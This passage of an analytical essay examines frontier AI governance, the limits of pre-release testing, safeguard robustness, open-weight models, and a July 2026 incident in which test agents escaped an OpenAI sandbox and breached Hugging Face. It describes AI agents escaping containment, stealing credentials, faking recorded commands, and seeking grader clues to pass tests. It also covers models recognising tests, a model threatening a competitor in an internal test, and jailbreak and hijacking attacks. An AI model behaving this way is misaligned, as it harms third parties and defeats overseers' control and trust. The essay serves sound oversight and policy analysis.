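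OpenAI had announced safeguards with the release, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions. These mostly protect against people who misuse the model. The Midas Project complained about a different danger, that the model might misbehave without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It told Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. According to Fortune, OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber abilities occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Under that reading, a model that was good at hacking but needed frequent human direction would not need the safeguards.

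This reading is reasonable for safety, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and published the clarification in the same document that reported on the release. A company that calls a change a clarification may even avoid SB 53's duty to justify material changes. Someone would have to establish what OpenAI had promised before the law could make the company keep its promise.

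California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Even if it had brought a case and won, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would have been tiny compared with the cost of serious safety work. In the first example, the test cost the firm $14 million more than it saved, so even a guaranteed fine of $1 million for skipping the test would not have changed the decision.

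### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

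Of these cases, this one best supports the view that companies keep their promises even when they have something to lose by it. OpenAI had spent money on the model, its competitors were releasing new ones, and no licensing law required it to stop. OpenAI later wrote, in describing its safety process, that stricter requirements were slowing releases, as one would expect if the requirements were affecting its decisions.

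OpenAI gave up little, however. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks. The company was also under unusual pressure, because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July and the government had shown in June that it could get a model taken offline without a licensing law. A second embarrassing failure might have hurt OpenAI much more than a short delay, so caution was in its own interest.

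Companies have a commercial reason to find and fix faults that hurt their paying customers, such as a model deceiving its users or going beyond its instructions. They have much less reason to fix a model that serves its customers well but also helps a criminal attack somebody else. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that a developer will act on bad results about a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it will act on bad results about misuse, which mostly harms strangers.

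## Can a developer's tests find the dangers?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests found a problem. But tests are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, so even a developer that always acts on bad results may release a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger.

If a model breaks into a simulated company network, its testers know that it can. But to release the model without special safeguards, the developer needs to know that it cannot, or at least will not, and failed attempts never fully prove this. The model may have lacked time or tools, or it may succeed once in fifty tries when the testers made only ten.

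The value of a reassuring result depends on how often the test would catch a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in five has some dangerous ability and that the test never raises a false alarm:

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Chance that a model is dangerous even though the test found nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

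In the last row, the developer learns almost nothing from the test, because the chance was already 20% before it. Developers can only estimate which row applies to their own tests, because they rarely have models whose dangers they already know.

Rare misbehaviour is hard to rule out too. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. A model that handles a million tasks a day could stay within that limit and still misbehave almost 3,000 times a day. The 0.3% figure also assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks.

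### One model, two results

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos could not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which is built around the technology that runs industrial equipment.

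The institute warned against concluding that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. The institute then received a checkpoint saved later in the model's development. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

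Some of the improvement was probably real, since the model had changed between the tests. Such changes are also a problem because outsiders often test an early snapshot, and their results may not hold for the version customers get.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The two ranges have no defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

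### Tests that are too easy

The institute also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though the institute limited how much computing the model could use. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate the length of task at which they start to fail, or tell whether they could do work that would take an expert a month.

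METR (2026) ran into the same problem in June, when it tested the later model Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, and could not find one. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and wanted more time, tests and information to be more confident. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

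A developer can add harder tests, but it still has to decide what score would be too high. Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. Most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold.

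In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. If no numerical threshold is set in advance, a series of small improvements could make a model dangerous without anyone noticing.

### Abilities that appear only with more computing

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use on a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a cap can hide a model's abilities. For about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks, models succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

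The institute then estimated the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours of human work with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a serious cyberattack is a long task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that larger token budgets also raise scores in mathematics and on general academic questions. It adds that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate models' abilities as the models improve.

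More computing does not improve scores on every task. On a set of healthcare tasks, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running attack code to see if it succeeds. Better tools also help, and UK AISI acknowledges that the simple software it put around the models in its short tasks lowered their scores.

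Cost limits attackers too, so a developer might reasonably worry less about an ability that is very expensive to use. But computing gets cheaper, so an ability that few criminals can afford at launch may become affordable to many while the model is still on sale.

### A few days before launch

Outside testers often get very little time. According to figures miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, UK AISI had seven days with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight with Opus 4.5 that November, and three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.5. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

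Other testers have had somewhat more time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its September report. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one developer had given outsiders continuous access for between two and three weeks at most.

In three days, testers can run the tests they prepared for the previous model. They have little chance to investigate a strange result or build tests for unexpected abilities, which prepared tests are most likely to miss.

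The developer can give itself more time. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. But competition discourages developers from taking much longer or letting outsiders do so.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

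In 43% of test transcripts, according to Anthropic's own figure from November, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counts the transcripts that score at least 6.

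The 96% and the 43% do not conflict, because they measure different things. UK AISI's 96% includes cases where a model considers that it might be in a test but behaves as it would have anyway. Anthropic's 43% is meant to leave those cases out, so it is the more worrying figure. The different definitions also make it hard to follow the trend back to Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down.

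Many tests look artificial, and a capable model can correctly notice this, so a high rate of test awareness does not show that the model is hiding bad intentions. The rate also does not show how this awareness affects behavior. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or take less care because it thinks the situation isn't real.

A high rate does make good behaviour in the tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in testing and act differently in use. How much weaker the evidence becomes depends on how much the model's behaviour changes. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this change for Mythos 5.2, in either direction. Without one, readers can't tell how much 43% should change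 their view of the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Test results can become harder to interpret even as they improve. METR (2026) observed substantial awareness of the test environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, an ordinary pre-release test could not settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

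### Do outsiders find more?

Independent testers don't depend on a model's sales, and they may see different behaviour than its developer does. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a company's own staff may see a slightly more cautious model than its customers do.

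UK AISI, a government body, ran Mythos 5 through a cyber exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The number of runs mattered, because someone who picked three of the 43 at random would have seen nothing wrong almost half the time.

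In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cyber tests. Its earlier assessments were therefore too confident by its later standard. UK AISI's result probably contributed to the change, but Anthropic had also found incidents in its own tests.

METR's quick reviews have mostly agreed with Anthropic, but the limits of those reviews make the agreement less reassuring. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model was well aligned. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its work on Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could then review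 and edit the text before METR approved it. METR took no payment for these evaluations, but it depended on the company for access.

METR learned more when it received far more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That is close to the doubling of AI progress that Anthropic's July policy set as a threshold, although faster research inside one company is not quite the same as faster AI progress. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to dispute that decision, and would have found it much harder to do so with only the company's figures.

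However, readers cannot check the estimate themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence.

| Outside test | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5 | Remote access and a little information from Anthropic | No upper limit on the model's abilities |
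| METR on Opus 5.5 | Remote access for 10 business days | Evidence about AI research, but none about alignment |
| UK AISI on Mythos 5, as described by Anthropic | Cyber safeguards switched off, internet switched on | Actions beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs |
| METR on research at Anthropic | Extensive internal information | A disputed threshold, with most of the best evidence redacted |

These cases suggest that access matters at least as much as independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because even a million documents can be as useless as none.

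Outside testers have failures too. After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests to improve its security and resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during the pause. A government that made release depend on one institute's tests would have had to delay such models or waive the tests.

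### What tests have caught

None of this makes testing useless. Anthropic's tests found the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview before any customer could use them.

The experience of Anthropic's partners suggests the company was right to be alarmed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that Mythos and similar models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Both companies had early access to Mythos and may have judged it generously, but they could also check the flaws it reported.

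Tests of behaviour have also produced warnings, including the results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview acted as a ruthless executive that made a competitor dependent on it and then threatened to cut off supplies, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026).

The methods are also getting better. UK AISI now tests models with several computing budgets to find the point where more computing stops helping. It is building cyber ranges with active defenders, and it has simulated work inside an AI company to see whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*,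 the study concluded that models could already start small "rogue deployments", a danger that a test of a finished product might miss.

Outside tests can lead directly to fixes. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works against a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

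Better tests make a missed danger less likely, but a developer still has to plan for one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release testing remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and authorising them repeatedly. This could work for models that developers host themselves, but the developer of an open-weight model has to rely much more on tests run before release.

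## Do the fixes hold after release?

A developer that finds a danger, before or after release, can respond in five main ways. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are further training, filters, limits on access, account monitoring, and withdrawal of the model. Companies usually combine several.

In further training, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for refusing them. This stops most people who ask openly for something dangerous, but not everyone who uses a jailbreak. It also works badly when a criminal and a security engineer would ask for the same thing. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attack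 code and stated no malicious purpose.

A filter is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. An attacker has to get past both the model and the filter, and the developer can update the filter without retraining the model. But filters, like models, have difficulty with ambiguous requests.

A developer that limits access to users it trusts has less need to judge each request. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This keeps out anonymous criminals, but not a dishonest employee of an approved company or someone who steals an employee's password.

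Developers also monitor accounts for patterns that a filter would miss, such as a request for help with an attack split into twenty harmless-looking questions. They can ban the user, but by then the user may already have some of the answers, and can open a new account or switch to another company's model.

Withdrawing a hosted model cuts off every user at once, including all the honest customers, so a company has a strong commercial reason to try everything else first. Withdrawal also can't take back attack code the model has already written.

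### How well safeguards withstand attack

The 40-fold improvement in safeguards that the UK government reported probably comes from comparing two models released six months apart. UK AISI's testers took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and 7 hours to jailbreak the second, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers (Davies, 2025).

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found this improvement only for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies reports that testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Developers seem to have put most of their effort into blocking the requests that could lead to the most deaths, which is sensible but leaves weaker protection against more ordinary crimes.

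More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In Davies's data, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies concludes that the gains in resistance came from engineering work on the safeguards. A company that doesn't do that work can therefore release a very capable model that is easy to misuse.

The testers eventually broke every system. Seven hours is not long for a determined criminal, but on a hosted model it may involve many failed attempts, giving the developer a chance to catch the attacker through monitoring. But whoever first finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and the next user may then need only minutes. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak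 becomes a poorer measure of safety.

A safeguard can also look stronger than it is if testers use only old attacks. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did, but new attacks that CAISI designed for it succeeded far more often than the known ones. The model is now old, but attackers still adapt to the safeguards they face, so testing with a fixed list of attacks will tend to overstate a model's resistance.

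Safeguards differ widely between companies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Z.ai's next model, done for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a competitor look careless, and resisting simple techniques is a low standard. Anthropic had also been in a dispute over a jailbreak of Fable in June.

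But government testers have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests.

### Repairs at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

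OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to users in a small trial, who liked it.

The trial was misleading. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it looked at the same kind of ratings when judging trials. Guerreiro and colleagues' case for limited trials assumes that a trial can reveal the harm, but here the harm probably helped make the trial look successful.

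By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the outside pressure on the company by then, including widespread reports from users and growing concern among AI experts and former executives.

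OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The following year it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits that promise.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the company's social network, X. Late on 7 July 2025, an update reactivated old instructions that encouraged Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The next day it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI disabled the replies about 16 hours after the update and apologised on 12 July. According to xAI, the underlying language model had not changed. If so, even a perfect test of that model before its release could have missed the problem.

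Grok's next major failure lasted much longer. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and it often did. Users needed no jailbreak, so an ordinary test of the image editor should have exposed the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

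On 9 January 2026 X limited the function to paying customers but did not remove it. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reporters could still get such images from Grok's separate app afterwards.

Both companies could make a large change within about a day of deciding to. OpenAI needed two days after the full rollout to decide that the model was at fault. xAI needed less than a day in July, when the offensive posts were obvious. In January, xAI took more than two weeks to deal with an equally obvious problem, and it made its main change only after governments had stepped in. The delay therefore seems to have had more to do with willingness to act than with engineering.

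These faults were also unusually easy to notice, because they appeared in public or in front of millions of users who could complain. A criminal who gets a model to write attack code will not publicize it, so the developer might take much longer to discover that kind of misuse.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI and xAI could repair their models because they ran the models themselves. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access. A developer gives up that control permanently when it publishes a model's weights. Safety training remains in every downloaded copy, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

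Open-weight models are easier to misuse than closed models even before anyone alters them. Davies found them about 15 times easier to compromise. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI did see GLM-5.2 refuse openly malicious requests, so the difference may come from how the testers worded their tasks, though both results matter little if someone removes the safeguards first.

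Z.ai tried to make its fixes before release. In August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone alter them. The delay gave the partners a short time to prepare, but the screening and monitoring don't protect against users who run the model without them.

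Z.ai also had a reasonable case for publishing the model. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few makers of closed models should not control them. UK AISI lists other benefits; a hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to the provider. The provider also cannot change or discontinue the hospital's copy, but for the same reason Z.ai cannot correct a copy that a criminal uses.

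Open-weight models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

### How much time a fix buys

A closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from criminals only until an open-weight model has it too. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first publicly available closed model that matched it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison of cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate for general ability.

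| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 6 (177 days) |

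The lag changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka's figures count only publicly available models, so they leave out the extra time defenders get when a developer gives them a new model before anyone else.

Matching a closed model once is also easier than matching it reliably. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company, in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But in 41 exercises on flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 exercises on average.

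Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the lag had broadly held since July. But closed models had made unusually large advances in the spring, and open-weight models were now catching up to those advances. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks.

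Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak that was helping criminals plan attacks. If open-weight models are six months behind, those criminals can get similar help about six months later from a model whose safeguards they can remove. The fix is still valuable if defenders use the time well. Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maker has repaired it and users have installed the update. A hospital that installs updates twice a year could take the whole six months to do so.

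A published fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox's 200 million users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read a user's files and steal their saved passwords.

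A closed model's lead in finding flaws gives little protection here, because attackers learn about the flaw from the published fix. Mozilla can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, but Z.ai can do nothing about the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

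## What if the harm happens during testing?

Most of the rules and promises described so far take effect when a developer releases its model. California requires a report on the model by the day of release, and OpenAI's framework calls for adequate safeguards before the release of a model with High abilities. This timing makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse the model, but less sense if the model can do serious harm while only its developer has it.

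Testing a model's hacking ability can itself cause harm, because the developer has to lower the model's safeguards and let it try to break into computers. Developers run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from other people's systems. In July 2026, models escaped from a sandbox at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

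### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must build a working attack on flawed software. The company ran the test without the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks.

Two models took part in the break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on, and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself. It never intended to release that model, so a law requiring a licence for release would not have covered it.

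Each copy of a model working on a task is an agent. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software from a shared server inside OpenAI, and this server became their way out. OpenAI gave these dates in a technical report in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the shared server, asking other agents for a missing file |
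| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the server to reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test take administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI discovers the takeover and rebuilds the server |
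| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

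The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories and took passwords and keys for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents also used stolen or exposed credentials on four other platforms.

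The immediate consequences were limited, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. But Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

Hugging Face detected the attack first and went to the police before it knew where the attack had come from. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role because agents set off an alarm two days later by attacking its own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

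OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents. The last alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin shutting down the test until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI.

### Why the repair in early July failed

When OpenAI rebuilt the shared server, it removed a password that many agents had been using and blocked the parts of the server they had exploited. This seemed to work at first, and three attempts to reach the internet failed. But agents could still use the server, which could still reach the internet. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way through, and they later exploited a previously unknown flaw.

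Fixing one flaw is a poor response to a model that OpenAI was testing because it might find new ones, though it is reasonable against an attacker who knows only that flaw. A safer repair would have assumed that the server would fail again and disconnected it from the internet. OpenAI did cut the server off from its research systems after 20 July.

The repair also did not change the models' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were leaving notes and reaching the internet. The company later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on. An OpenAI team had seen some of the notes in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

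The design of the test made matters worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. Agents that could not do what OpenAI had asked kept looking for a way to cheat.

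OpenAI could have removed the tasks that no model had solved, but it would have learned less about future models that might solve them. It could also have given the agents less time, since it found that they were more likely to join in the longer they worked. But UK AISI's experiments with computing budgets show that a tight limit can hide a model's abilities. Testing a dangerous ability thoroughly is therefore risky, and the developer needs a stronger sandbox to do it.

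### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority did not take part.

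Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the automated grader to check how they had got it, which it apparently did not do. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader, while OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They were trying to pass a test, which did not require any wish to harm Hugging Face.

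METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had faked some of the recorded commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that no attempt it had seen affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may refer to different records, a difference that matters because developers rely on such records to find out what their models have done.

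Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR wrote that the report noted any omission important to its conclusions.

The main limit was the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI asked the investigators to cover 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but METR and Redwood could not assess why staff had let the test continue in June or restarted it in July. Anyone deciding whether to rely on developers' fixes would want an independent answer to those questions.

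METR also acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the details of the attack.

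### Warnings from staff

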